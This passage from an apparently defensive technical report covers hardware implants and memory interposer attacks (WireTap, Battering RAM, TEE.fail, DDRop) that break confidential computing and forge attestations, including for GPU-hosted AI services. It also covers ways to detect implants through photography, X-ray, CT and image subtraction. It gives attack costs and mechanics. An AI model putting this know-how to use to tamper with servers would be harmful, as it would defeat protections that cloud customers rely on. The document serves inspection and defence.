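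A substituted chip can also match its entry in the parts list. FitzPatrick and a colleague used to show audiences two chips and ask which was malicious. One was a simple logic chip that compares pairs of bits. The other was a microcontroller programmed to give the same answers and also store the last 1,024 bits. Both would pass a basic electrical test and a check against a list that gives only the part number and position. An X-ray might distinguish them, since a microcontroller usually has a larger piece of silicon and a different pattern of connecting wires, but the inspector would need a genuine chip from the same manufacturer to compare.

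Data sheets are a poor substitute for a genuine chip when checking for fakes. Harrison and colleagues explain that data sheets rarely specify a chip's surface texture or the style of its markings, and allow generous tolerances for its dimensions. A fake can therefore differ visibly from the real part and still fall within the published limits.

X-rays can also raise false suspicions. Securing Hardware gives the example of a package containing two pieces of silicon, which can look like a hidden implant but may just be a microcontroller with its flash memory. Several small components may also share one package for convenience. In the interview with Fisher, FitzPatrick advises asking an engineer who has designed that kind of equipment before calling a part malicious. For a strange chip on a network card, someone who has built network cards will often be more useful than a security specialist.

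## Memory interposers used against confidential computing

Server memory is easier to tamper with than any of the parts in these demonstrations, because the modules plug into sockets and come out by hand. Since 2025, several academic teams have put a small circuit board, called a memory interposer, between a module and its socket and used it to defeat the processor features that protect a customer's data from whoever runs the server. No public report describes a spy or criminal using an interposer.

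Confidential computing keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory. It also lets the processor send the remote customer a signed report, called an attestation, that proves what the processor is running.

Intel's SGX protects part of a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are separate computers simulated in software on a shared server.

The idea of tapping the memory is older, but it used to look expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes Membuster, in which an interposer copied memory signals to a bench analyser. The attack revealed which addresses a program used, but not the data. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, that work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The recent attacks cost far less:

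| Attack | Memory | Protection broken | Interposer | Supporting equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | SGX | Passive, under $1,000 | Second-hand logic analyser | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Active, about $50 | No bench instrument | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Passive, under $1,000 | Second-hand logic analyser | Intel attestation key; signing keys on AMD |
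| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Active, $159 with its controller | Small microcontroller board | Access to TDX memory; forged attestation |

A passive interposer only copies the signals for an instrument to record, while an active one changes them. Current servers use DDR5 memory, and DDR4 is the previous generation. All four attacks assume the attacker also controls the server's operating system, a threat confidential computing is supposed to withstand.

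### Why repeated ciphertext gives data away

Server processors encrypt each small block of memory with a secret key K and the block's address A. If P is the original data, the encrypted version, or ciphertext, is

C = E(K, A, P).

The ciphertext depends only on the data, its address and the key. The same data at the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes (*TEE Anchor*, 2026).

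An attacker using an interposer to watch the memory bus can't decrypt the data, because the key never leaves the processor, but they can tell when a value repeats at an address because its ciphertext repeats too. If a program keeps writing either "yes" or "no" to one address, the attacker sees only two ciphertexts. Once they learn what one of them means, they can read every later answer.

Longer secrets are also at risk if a program handles them in small pieces. If it processes a 256-bit key four bits at a time, and each piece leads to one of 16 recognisable ciphertexts, an attacker can reconstruct the whole key from 64 observations, even though its 2²⁵⁶ possible values are far too many to try. This works even against cryptographic code carefully written to take the same time to run whatever the key, because the attacker learns the pieces from the ciphertexts rather than the timing.

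The standard remedy is to include a count n that goes up with every write:

C = E(K, A, n, P).

Repeated data then no longer looks repeated. But the processor has to store a count for every piece of memory. With a 7-byte count for each 64 bytes, a server with 1 TB of memory would need about 110 GB for the counts. The processor would also have to protect the counts, or an attacker could put back an old count along with the old data.

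Intel's earlier version of SGX, for PCs, did not encrypt memory in this predictable way, but it could protect only 512 MB. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel weakened the encryption to raise the limit to 1 TB.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap to watch the memory bus. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how they used it to extract the key that signs SGX attestations. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with this key can pose as genuine SGX hardware and run the customer's code without protection. Intel says WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors.

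Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory rather than only observing it. The interposer at first passes every signal through unchanged. Later, "with just a flip of a switch", as its designers told The Hacker News (2025), it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then copy encrypted data and put it back later. The processor accepts the old ciphertext because it has no counter to distinguish old data from new.

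The same team achieved a similar effect in 2024 with BadRAM, which rewrote a small settings chip on the memory module. Because BadRAM altered firmware, no image would have shown it. KU Leuven reports that Intel and AMD released software fixes for BadRAM, but that the new attack worked despite them. Attackers who can no longer use BadRAM may therefore have to use a visible method, which inspectors have a better chance of detecting.

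### TEE.fail and Nvidia's attestation

TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5. Chuang and colleagues built the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the signals with an outdated logic analyser not intended for the job. They could watch only one of a server's 16 or more memory channels, so they changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. An attacker can do the same with whichever slot is easiest to reach, so an inspector has to check every slot.

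On a fully updated Intel server, the researchers needed only one signing operation to extract the key that gives both SGX and TDX attestations their authority. With that key they could sign attestations for software that had no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from malicious software, but it does not stop someone from reading the ciphertext off the bus.

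Chuang and colleagues also got past Nvidia's confidential computing, which extends these protections to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models. A customer of such a service relies on two attestations, one for the main processor and one for the GPU. The researchers forged the first and passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own for the second. They demonstrated this on a service for hosting programming notebooks and on a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection.

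The attack used a genuine GPU attestation from another machine, so it did not require breaking the GPU's encryption or extracting a key from it. The GPU also had no separate memory module to tap, since a data-centre GPU normally has its memory in the same package as the processor. An inspector who concentrates on the GPU boards because they are the valuable part of an AI server would miss this attack.

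The stolen key is an even bigger problem for inspection because it can sign false attestations on any computer. An attacker can buy one suitable Intel server and extract its key at home, without touching the victim's hardware. X-raying every server in the victim's data centre would find nothing wrong, because the altered machine was never there.

### DDRop and memory that stays out of date

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes the attack that should concern inspectors most. DDR5's redesigned commands had made Battering RAM's redirection impractical, so the new interposer instead makes the memory module reject selected writes and blocks the error message that would alert the processor. The old data stays in place, and the processor later reads it as if it were new.

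The encryption does not prevent this because it lacks freshness, a guarantee that data is the latest version. The researchers compare the memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone stops a new line from reaching the page, the owner later unlocks the book and finds an old line that looks valid.

On TDX, dropping certain memory writes gave the researchers access to any address in memory. They used it to switch a victim's virtual machine into a debugging mode that lets the server's own software read the virtual machine's contents. Each attempt has a 50% chance of working, so the chance that at least one of five attempts works is about 97%. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the victim's attestation showed no change.

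The researchers also made their own virtual machine pass for someone else's. A TDX attestation includes a measurement of the software that the machine started with, and they replaced their machine's measurement with that of a legitimate program. A customer checking the attestation would have accepted a machine with a backdoor.

TDX has an optional stronger mode that stores a short authentication code with the data. This protects other customers' virtual machines from the debugging attack but does not stop the false measurement, because a dropped write leaves both the old data and its matching code in place. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The researchers showed they could also interfere with protected machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, but they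 demonstrated the forged attestation only on TDX.

### Whether physical attacks are the vendors' problem

AMD and Intel both responded that TEE.fail falls outside their threat models, the lists of attacks a product is meant to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors are affected, and maintains the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

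The Membuster paper describes the standard SGX threat model as trusting only the processor package and the protected program, and assuming that an attacker may tap the memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) is therefore too simple, at least for SGX, when it says that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. The stronger encryption in the PC version of SGX suited the standard model much better than the server version's does.

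The researchers reply that customers use the technology as if it resisted physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues give the example of blockchain networks that anyone can join from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation. The operator of a machine on such a network has it at home and stands to profit from cheating. In BuilderNet, which helps assemble Ethereum blocks, a dishonest operator could see other people's pending transactions and trade ahead of them without being caught. In the Secret network, one extracted key led to the master key for every private contract.

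De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. The vendors disclosed the exclusion in their documentation. But a provider owns the building and employs the technicians, so if the protection fails when a technician opens the case, customers still have to trust the provider's staff, even though they paid for a service meant to make that unnecessary.

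Intel has told the TEE.fail team that it cannot repair the memory encryption in current processors with an update. Networks have therefore begun to check where a machine is, or to accept only particular processors in places known to be secure. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines, and argues that a well-guarded data centre makes interposers much harder to install. This is a sensible defence against a stranger with a server at home, but it does little against the three groups that De Meulemeester and colleagues list as likely to have access: data-centre insiders, people who transport equipment or set it up, and authorities who can compel a provider to cooperate.

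### Bench equipment and a device that could stay inside

A running WireTap or TEE.fail attack would be hard to overlook. The interposer raises one memory module above its neighbours, and probe wires connect it to an instrument that won't fit inside the server, so anyone walking past the rack could see the instrument without special imaging. The TEE.fail interposer also requires the memory to run more slowly than normal, which De Meulemeester and colleagues say makes it easier to notice.

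But the bench equipment doesn't have to stay connected for long. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. Once the attacker has the key, they can remove the interposer and put the module back in its socket. The attack involves no soldering, so it leaves no disturbed joints on the board. The module's gold contacts might have fresh scratches, but so might those of any module a technician had removed and reinserted.

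DDRop is different because the equipment is small enough to leave in place. The interposer is a compact board of switches that runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. After that, the attacker can do everything from software. The researchers' list of parts gives a good idea of what an inspector would find:

| Part | Cost |
|---|---|
| Interposer circuit board, with stencil | $45 |
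| Interposer components | $30 |
| Controller circuit board | $4 |
| Controller components | $40 |
| Teensy 4.1 microcontroller | $40 |

The prices are for a batch of ten and exclude development and assembly. Lotes, a connector manufacturer, supplies parts for the interposer, so the interposer probably has its own memory socket for the displaced module. The Teensy is a hobby board of about 61 by 18 mm, more than 800 times the area of an 0603 part. It sits on a separate controller board, which needs power and a connection to the interposer, so there is probably a cable too.

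An ordinary photograph taken with the lid off should reveal this equipment, although in many servers the inspector would first have to lift a plastic air duct off the memory. A photograph from directly above is the least useful because it shows only the top edges of the modules. In a side view at 0.1 mm per pixel, a module raised 10 mm by the interposer would appear 100 pixels higher. A height map would also show the added height.

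The inspector can make this comparison within a single server, without a golden reference from another. Intel requires at least eight memory modules before SGX or TDX will work, so the inspector can compare a suspect module with at least seven others. They should all stand at the same height in identical sockets. An attacker could defeat the comparison by fitting an interposer under every module, but that would cost more and take longer.

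The lid may not close over an interposer in the thinnest standard servers. These are about 44 mm tall, and an ordinary memory module is about 31 mm, which leaves 13 mm for the case, the main board, the base of the socket and the interposer. Taller servers, including most that hold eight GPUs, have more space.

In a 2D X-ray taken through the lid, the modules appear edge-on as thin dark lines. An interposer would put a second row of metal contacts over those of the original socket, so one line would look darker or thicker than the others. The separate controller board would be easier to recognise because its chips lie flat or at least away from the modules. X-rays are mainly useful when the inspector is not allowed to open the case. CT would show the two stacked sockets, but removing the module would reveal the interposer sooner.

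A modified memory module would be much harder to detect than a separate interposer, because it could stand at the normal height in its normal socket. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention that someone could swap one in during transit, though they built only the separate interposer. An inspector would have to remove the module, photograph both faces and compare every chip with a genuine module of the same make and revision. Finding a substitute inside a chip package would require an X-ray or CT scan, which is still fairly practical because a module is small, flat and easy to scan without the rest of the server.

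An attacker who controls the server's software may not need any of this hardware. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on SEV-SNP. The attack misdirects data while AMD's security processor is setting up the memory protections, which leaves some of them switched off. The attacker can then read and change protected memory or forge valid attestations, as with an interposer. Optical or X-ray inspection would not catch this attack because it does not alter the server's hardware.

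### Fitting the interposer after the last inspection

A factory image can show that a server left the factory without an interposer, but it can't rule out one installed later. This limitation matters more for memory interposers than for most of the implants described so far, because soldering an implant to a board takes skill and usually time, while swapping memory is routine work for any data-centre technician.

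The image is still useful as a reference if someone inspects the server again when it arrives. This second inspection would cover the journey, but not the technicians who work on the machine afterwards. Repeated inspections help only if the interposer stays long enough for one of them to catch it. Suppose that an inspector opens a server once a year on a day that the attacker can't predict. If the interposer is in place for d days, the chance that the visit coincides with it is

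d/365.

If a server is inspected on one random day a year, the chance that the inspection falls while an interposer is installed is about 8% for one that stays for 30 days. It is about 0.3% for one that an attacker installs and removes within a day, as with TEE.fail. Inspecting on a random day of each month would raise these chances to about 83% and 3%. In a large data centre, that would mean opening thousands of servers every month, which would also give a dishonest inspector more chances to install something.

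Imaging servers before sealing them would be more useful, provided the seal prevents access to the memory and is unique to each server. The result of the last inspection would then hold for as long as the seal stayed intact. But technicians have to break the seal whenever they replace a failed memory module. After each repair, someone the customer trusts would have to photograph the inside again before applying a new seal.

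## How small a working implant can be

A memory interposer has to be large because a DDR5 module has 288 contacts, but an implant that touches only a few wires can be much smaller. An inspector has to decide how small a part to look for before choosing a camera or an X-ray setting. Hudson thought an implant would fit inside an 0603 resistor, but the one he built was larger. Since then, a complete microcontroller about the size of an 0603 resistor has gone on sale for 20 cents.

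### A microcontroller the size of a resistor

Texas Instruments' MSPM0C1104 microcontroller is about the size of an 0603 part, which covers 1.28 square millimetres. Grudzinski (2025), writing for the manufacturer, gives nominal dimensions of 1.50 by 0.86 mm, almost exactly the same area, and a thickness of 0.35 mm. The company's *TI introduces the world's smallest MCU* (2025) gives a larger area of 1.38 square millimetres. That matches the dimensions of 1.6 by 0.861 mm in Benson's *Texas Instruments Debuts 'World's Smallest' MCU at Embedded World* (2025), which probably include the manufacturing tolerance.

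| Microcontroller | Dimensions | Area | Compared with an 0603 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATtiny85, as Elkins used it | 5 × 5 mm | 25 mm² | 20 times |
| NXP Kinetis KL03 | 1.6 × 2.0 mm | 3.2 mm² | 2.5 times |
| Huada HCL32L110 | 1.6 × 1.4 mm | 2.24 mm² | 1.75 times |
| MSPM0C1104 | 1.6 × 0.861 mm | 1.38 mm² | 1.08 times |

The NXP and Huada dimensions come from heise online's *Smallest microcontroller has eight connections on 1.38 square millimeters*. Texas Instruments advertises its chip as 38% smaller than the competition without naming a competitor, but the size of the Huada chip matches that figure exactly. Altium's guide for circuit designers, *7 Trends Shaping MCUs in 2026*, still uses the MSPM0C1104 as its leading example of a miniature controller.

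The chip has 16 KB of memory, twice as much as the ATtiny85 that Elkins put in a firewall, in about one eighteenth of the area. It can communicate over serial ports, I2C and the flash bus. But its processor runs at no more than 24 MHz, and flash buses commonly run at tens of megahertz, so it would have time for about one instruction per bit. The chip is therefore better evidence of how small an implant could be if it used a slow serial port than if it altered firmware on the flash bus.

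The chip has the same area as a resistor but looks different. Its package is bare silicon with eight solder balls underneath, so a photograph shows a plain silvery or painted rectangle without a resistor's metal end caps. The balls would stand out in an X-ray, because a ball 0.2 mm across absorbs about 21% of a 100 keV beam passing through its centre.

### Testing Hudson's estimate of 100 processor cores

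Hudson told his audience that around 100 Cortex-M0 processors would fit in the area of an 0603 resistor. The Cortex-M0 is a small processor core that Arm licenses to chip makers, and its data sheet gives the core's area for two generations of manufacturing technology:

| Process | Configuration | Area of one core | Cores in 1.28 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | Minimum | 0.0073 mm² | 175 |
| 40 nm | Typical | 0.0155 mm² | 82 |
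| 90 nm | Minimum | 0.0303 mm² | 42 |
| 90 nm | Typical | 0.0604 mm² | 21 |

Hudson's estimate is about right for the 40 nm process and too high for the older one, but the data sheet's figures cover only the core's logic, not program memory or contacts. The MSPM0C1104, which is slightly larger in area than an 0603, contains just one core, of a closely related type. If that core is about as large as a typical Cortex-M0, it takes up 1% to 4% of the chip. Hudson was right that processing power does not limit how small an implant can be, but nearly all of a real chip's area goes to things other than the core.

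### Contacts, memory and power

The MSPM0C1104 has eight solder balls in 1.38 square millimetres, or about 0.17 square millimetres per ball. At the same density, the six contacts needed for full access to a flash bus would take up about 1 square millimetre. A reader of Light Blue Touchpaper pointed out that standard six-terminal packages already come as small as 1.05 mm square and would look less out of place than the ceramic part in Bloomberg's pictures.

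A conventional package takes up far more space than the silicon. heise online lists a version of the MSPM0C1104 that also has eight connections but covers 4 square millimetres, and Grudzinski describes a 20-pin version that covers 9 square millimetres.

Research chips show that a complete computer can be much smaller without conventional contacts. Lassiter, Lee and colleagues built swimming robots measuring 0.21 by 0.34 by 0.05 mm (*Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute*, 2025). Each contains a processor, memory, temperature sensors, solar cells and a receiver for instructions sent by light. About 18 of them would cover the area of an 0603 part.

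The robots can be this small because they use very little power. They run on about 100 nanowatts, and their solar cells still take up most of their surface, according to the University of Michigan's *World's smallest programmable robots perform tasks* (2025). They would not work in a dark server case. An implant could draw power from the board instead of using solar cells, but it would then need contacts, which also take up space.

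The small power supply also limits memory. Dense commercial memory leaks too much current for the robots, so Lassiter and colleagues used larger storage cells and had room for only about 500 bits. Even a 100-byte script like the kind Hudson's implant inserted would need 800 bits. The researchers estimate that a more advanced process could increase the memory nearly 100-fold if leakage stayed low, which would give about 6 KB.

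An ordinary microcontroller needs much more power than the robots do. The MSPM0C1104 draws about 2.1 milliamps at full speed, based on Benson's figure of 87 microamps per megahertz. The flash chip's data sheet specifies an output of 100 microamps, which would run the microcontroller at only about 1.1 MHz. Markettos suspected that the flash chip can deliver a few milliamps, but the same current also has to carry the data. An implant with only two contacts, such as Hudson's, would therefore probably need a custom low-power chip.

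### Why a radio needs more room

Antennas haven't shrunk the way transistors have because their size depends on the wavelength of the signal. A simple, efficient antenna is about a quarter of a wavelength long:

length = c/(4f),

where c is the speed of light and f is the frequency. At 2.4 GHz, which Wi-Fi and Bluetooth use, the length is 31 mm. The radio boards in the NSA's 2008 catalogue were between 16 and 51 mm long.

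Designers can make an antenna much shorter than this, but it then works well only over a narrow range of frequencies. The engineer Lan Jen Chu derived the basic limit in 1948. If a lossless antenna fits inside a sphere of radius a, its bandwidth is at most roughly

bandwidth = f / [1/(ka)³ + 1/(ka)], with k = 2πf/c.

An 0603 part fits inside a sphere with a radius of 0.9 mm, and a lossless antenna of that size would have a bandwidth of at most about 0.2 MHz at 2.4 GHz. A Bluetooth channel is 1 or 2 MHz wide. A real antenna would have a wider bandwidth because of its losses, but it would turn most of the transmitter's power into heat. At 60 GHz, a quarter of a wavelength is only 1.25 mm, but a metal server case blocks signals at that frequency well.

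A small part with no visible antenna can still be an implant. It can use a long copper trace on the board as its antenna, or send data through the server's own network connection. An implant that takes over the management controller needs no radio, because the controller is already on a network.

An inspector should plan for a part about 1 mm square if the implant needs full access to the flash bus. A custom chip with two contacts could be smaller, about 0.35 square millimetres at the MSPM0C1104's contact density, which would fit in an 0402 passive component (1.0 by 0.5 mm). Both are large enough to photograph. At 20 micrometres per pixel, an 0402 part covers 50 by 25 pixels, and even one of the robots would cover about 17 by 10.

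### Chips between the board's layers

Some manufacturers embed chips inside circuit boards, mostly in small power and radio modules where surface space is scarce. They grind the chip to a thickness of typically 0.05 to 0.15 mm and place it on an inner layer or in a cut-out. They press resin and glass fibre around it, use a laser to drill tiny holes down to its contacts, and plate the holes with copper.

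The MSPM0C1104 is 0.35 mm thick and could fit inside a server board. The copper layers in Facebook's 14-layer board are roughly 0.14 mm apart on average, so the factory would have to thin the chip first or cut through at least one copper layer to make room for it.

To bury chips between the layers of a board, a factory needs chips with copper contacts instead of solder balls, machines that can handle very thin silicon without cracking it, and placement accurate to a few hundredths of a millimetre. It also has to test each chip beforehand, because nobody can replace a faulty one once the layers are together. A factory that makes only ordinary server boards may have none of this equipment, which is one more reason to doubt Bloomberg's account of buried chips.

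An attacker could instead change the design files before they reach a factory that does embed chips, and the factory's staff might then treat the extra part as legitimate. Hudson thought the customer would very likely notice, and he recommended that a separate company check random boards against the original design.

An X-ray would again show the metal more clearly than the chip, because a copper-filled hole 0.1 mm deep absorbs roughly ten times as much of the beam as silicon of the same thickness.

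### A different chip in the same package

An attacker who can replace a large chip with an altered one in the same type of package doesn't need a tiny implant. A photograph of the altered board may match the reference, because the only difference is inside the package.

Counterfeiters already rely on buyers trusting the outside of a chip. *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware* (bunnie, Cross and Marble, 2019), a talk given by Andrew "bunnie" Huang, describes a chip with the markings of a secure microcontroller. Dissolving the top of the package revealed a simple buffer chip, which only passes signals along. In another case, about 3% of a batch of 1,000 robot controllers failed their tests. Huang looked closely at the failed boards and saw a small white rectangle on each one's main chip, where someone had removed the letters that identified it as an engineering sample.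 The mark was visible to the naked eye, but he noticed it only when he examined the boards that had failed.

Both were ordinary frauds rather than implants, but they show that a convincing label is weak evidence of what a package contains. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, also opened genuine-looking memory cards sold as the same Kingston 2 GB product and found very different chips inside.

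Adding a chip to a package is also fairly easy. Every microSD card contains at least two chips, and manufacturers can stack 16 or 17 in one package. A used machine for connecting chips with fine wires costs about $7,000.

### What an X-ray shows inside a package

As with FitzPatrick's lookalike microcontroller, an inspector can compare the outline of the silicon and its connecting wires with those of a genuine chip. But the outline can be hard to see on an assembled board. In an X-ray shown by bunnie and colleagues, a dark square that looks like the chip is the solder pad beneath the chip, which hides the much fainter silicon. If two chips are stacked, their wires overlap when seen from above, and the only clue may be that some wires are slightly longer than usual. A side view or CT can separate them, though the speakers warn that CT is not foolproof.

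A thin chip between a bare chip and its solder balls would be harder still to find. Manufacturers already make chips 0.1 to 0.2 mm thick with connections running straight through the silicon. Such an implant could leave every solder ball in its original place, and the balls would help to hide it from X-rays. A visible seam at the edge would be weak evidence of an implant, because many genuine chips have a coating that leaves a similar line. The talk calls such an implant nearly undetectable, which may be too pessimistic. Unless the attacker also thinned the original chip, the stack would stand at least 0.1 mm too high, and a good height map could measure that.

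An X-ray system that can image a whole board cannot show a chip's transistor circuits. By Huang's figures, a logic gate made in a 28 nm process is about 0.8 micrometres tall. A system that resolves 10 micrometres would blur about a hundred such gates into one spot, so an altered circuit with the same outline and wiring would look normal.

Sharper imaging methods are impractical for checking a server. X-ray ptychography can reconstruct transistor patterns without damaging the chip, but it needs a synchrotron, an X-ray source the size of a building. Shipping the chip there and back gives a courier another chance to swap it. Electron microscopes can also image individual transistors, but only after the metal above them is etched away, which destroys the chip.

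Huang's method uses infrared light, which passes through silicon at wavelengths above about 1,000 nanometres. He removes the infrared filter from an ordinary digital camera, shines an infrared lamp on the back of the chip and photographs the circuits through the silicon. This works while the chip is on the board, but only if the back is exposed, because a black plastic package blocks the view.

In one of bunniestudios' infrared images, each pixel covers about 1.67 micrometres, so large blocks such as memory are clear but individual gates are not. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* reports that infrared images of a 22 nm chip can still be used to set an upper limit on how many bits a memory block could hold. This could expose extra memory that the chip's designer had hidden from software checks.

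Huang suggests combining infrared images with self-tests that the chip runs on its own circuits. An altered chip could fake the results, but a well-designed test would force the attacker to add enough circuitry for the camera to detect. He acknowledges that infrared imaging, ptychography and electron microscopes would all miss some changes. For example, an attacker could change the doping of a few transistors (the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts) without changing any shapes on the chip. Huang and colleagues say that detecting this takes chemical treatment or X-ray spectroscopy.

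### From easiest to hardest to see

bunnie and colleagues group alterations by whether finding them takes the naked eye, an X-ray or an electron microscope. The ranking below follows the same progression in more detail. "Demonstrated" means that researchers have publicly built or hidden a device of that kind, while "inferred" means that the entry rests on component data or a published proposal. The order of the inferred entries is a judgement, because nobody has compared them in a test.

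| | Alteration | Size | What could reveal it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate board on wires or a connector | Centimetres | A photograph with the lid off | Demonstrated, for example by memory interposers |
| 2 | Added chip in a plastic package | About 5 mm square | A photograph and a parts list | Demonstrated by Elkins |
| 3 | Added bare microcontroller | About 1.5 × 0.9 mm | A close photograph, or its solder balls in an X-ray | Inferred from a chip on sale |
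| 4 | Chip inside a resistor's body | 1.6 × 0.8 mm | Its internal connections in an X-ray or CT | Inferred; Hudson's working device was larger |
| 5 | Chip under a coil or capacitor | Small enough for the part to cover it | Extra solder or tracks in an X-ray | Demonstrated by IHP |
| 6 | Chip between the board's layers | 0.05–0.15 mm thick | Extra copper in an X-ray or CT | Inferred from commercial embedding |
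| 7 | Extra chip stacked in a genuine package | No change outside | CT, or an X-ray from the side | Inferred from commercial stacking |
| 8 | Thin chip between a bare chip and its solder balls | 0.1–0.2 mm thick | Perhaps the added height | Inferred |
| 9 | Altered circuits with the same outline and wiring | No change outside | Infrared for large changes; otherwise ptychography or an electron microscope | Inferred |
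| 10 | Changed doping | No change in shape | Chemical treatment or spectroscopy | Inferred from a published proposal |

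## Tests of imaging on altered and suspect boards

Most published tests of circuit-board imaging measure how well it finds factory defects, so there is little direct evidence of how often it would catch an implant. *Quality Inspection of Printed Circuit Board Pin Insertion via Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports a July 2026 search that found 362 papers on circuit boards and artificial intelligence, more than half of them from 2024 or later. Most are about quality control, such as recognising parts and reading their markings. In the few results relevant to implants, the software performed well on familiar boards and very poorly on unfamiliar ones.

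### Subtracting the image of a clean board

Supermicro, the company in Bloomberg's disputed report, owns a US patent on finding added parts by image subtraction. It applied in September 2020 and received the patent in March 2023. The NSA's BEACHCOMB article had described the basic idea about thirty years earlier, but *Inspection of circuit boards for unauthorized modifications* (Wo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the whole procedure:

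1. The inspector takes an X-ray or photograph of a board known to be good (the gold board) and of the board under inspection. The software gives both images the same width and height.
2. The software looks for four reference marks, such as the mounting holes near the corners. It converts each image to pure black and white, removes small specks and discards any shape smaller than a mounting hole. It then takes the shape farthest from the centre in each quarter of the image.
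3. Using these marks, it corrects the perspective of both images so that they line up.
4. It blurs both images slightly.
5. It subtracts the brightness of the inspected board from that of the gold board at every pixel.
6. It highlights differences above a chosen threshold, marks them on the image of the inspected board, enlarges the area and alerts an inspector.

Four marks are enough because a perspective correction has eight unknown numbers. It moves a point (x, y) to

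x′ = (ax + by + c)/(gx + hy + 1), y′ = (dx + ey + f)/(gx + hy + 1),

and each mark supplies two equations, one for x′ and one for y′.

The correction is exact only for points at the same height as the marks. If the camera is 500 mm above the board and the inspected board lies 5 mm to one side of where the gold board was, the top of a 30 mm tall heat sink is still about 0.3 mm out of place after the correction, or 16 pixels at 20 micrometres per pixel. This is one reason for the blurring, which softens the edges of tall parts such as heat sinks and memory sockets.

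Blurring also makes fine details harder to find, including the gold connecting wires that are among the best signs of a chip inside a resistor's body. A wire 0.025 mm thick absorbs about 22% of a 100 keV beam, but if the software averages the image over 0.25 mm, the contrast falls to about 2%.

One version of the method ignores negative differences. Dense parts look dark in these X-rays, so an added part gives a positive difference and a missing part gives a negative one. Wo and colleagues treat a missing part as an assembly error, since an attacker normally adds something. But a silicon chip in place of a ceramic resistor absorbs about one percentage point less of the beam, so that spot looks slightly brighter and gives a negative difference. The software would ignore the silicon and could detect only the metal connected to it.

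The same rule would work badly on photographs. The chip Bloomberg described was grey or off-white, so it would look brighter than a dark green board and give a negative difference, which the rule discards. The patent also covers a version that keeps every non-zero difference, which would avoid this problem but also flag missing parts.

The patent contains no test results. It shows that Supermicro wanted to protect this method, but not that the company uses it or that it works reliably. *ESRPCB* (2025), a paper on finding tiny board defects, reports that image subtraction is vulnerable to shifts and rotation and often fails to detect missing or undersized components. Newer methods are designed to be more tolerant. *RefDiffNet* (2026) describes one called ChangeChip, which compares small neighbourhoods instead of single pixels and groups similar mismatches.

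### A test on production boards

*Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging* (Weiss, 2025) reports the closest published test to an implant search. Weiss is an employee of Cybord, which sells visual inspection software. The paper describes a system that examines the photographs factories already take for optical inspection. One program finds every visible part, and another traces the outline of each part's body and solder pads. The system compares these with a layout learned from 20 to 100 reference boards, and a third program classifies each difference, for example as a missing, added, rotated or reworked part.

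Weiss reports an accuracy above 99.3%, with fewer than 0.5% false positives and fewer than 1% false negatives. The system takes less than a second per board. It found a wire soldered between two points after production and a part soldered on top of a chip. It also found a crystal oscillator from a different manufacturer by comparing it with 50 production boards. An inspector would look for changes like these, and the wire and the stacked part would be good clues to a crude implant.

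The percentages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of altered boards or say whether the rates are per part or per board. Accuracy is an especially weak measure when alterations are rare. If one part in 3,000 is an implant, a program that never raises an alarm classifies about 99.97% of parts correctly. The false-negative rate is more useful, but an experiment would have to test about 300 altered parts and detect all of them to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

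In a separate test on ordinary parts, the system found 96% of them on clean production boards, and 96% of its detections were correct. On dirty scrap boards, the figures fell to 89% and 78%. The 96% detection rate does not necessarily contradict the low false-negative rate, because the system can also detect an alteration by its effect on the layout or solder. But at that rate, it would fail to recognise about 60 parts on a board with 1,500.

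The resolution is also unclear. The software worked on images of 640 by 640 pixels. If one image covered a board 330 mm long, each pixel would be about half a millimetre wide, and an 0603 part would measure only about 3 by 1.5 pixels. The system presumably divided larger photographs into pieces, but without the scale we cannot tell how small an added part it could find.

Weiss tested part detection on boards that were new to the software, but does not say whether their designs were also new. The search for alterations used reference boards of the same design. The results are therefore more relevant to a manufacturer with hundreds of identical boards than to a buyer with one unfamiliar server.

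### Boards the software has not seen before

In *PCB-MC*, Villa, Gibson and Talavera (2026) tested how well software could find missing components on unfamiliar board designs. Their collection has 615 images of 197 kinds of board. They trained the software on about 70% of the designs and tested it on the rest, with no design appearing in both sets. Each image given to the software was 1,024 pixels square. The researchers had marked the missing components by looking for exposed pads and printed outlines.

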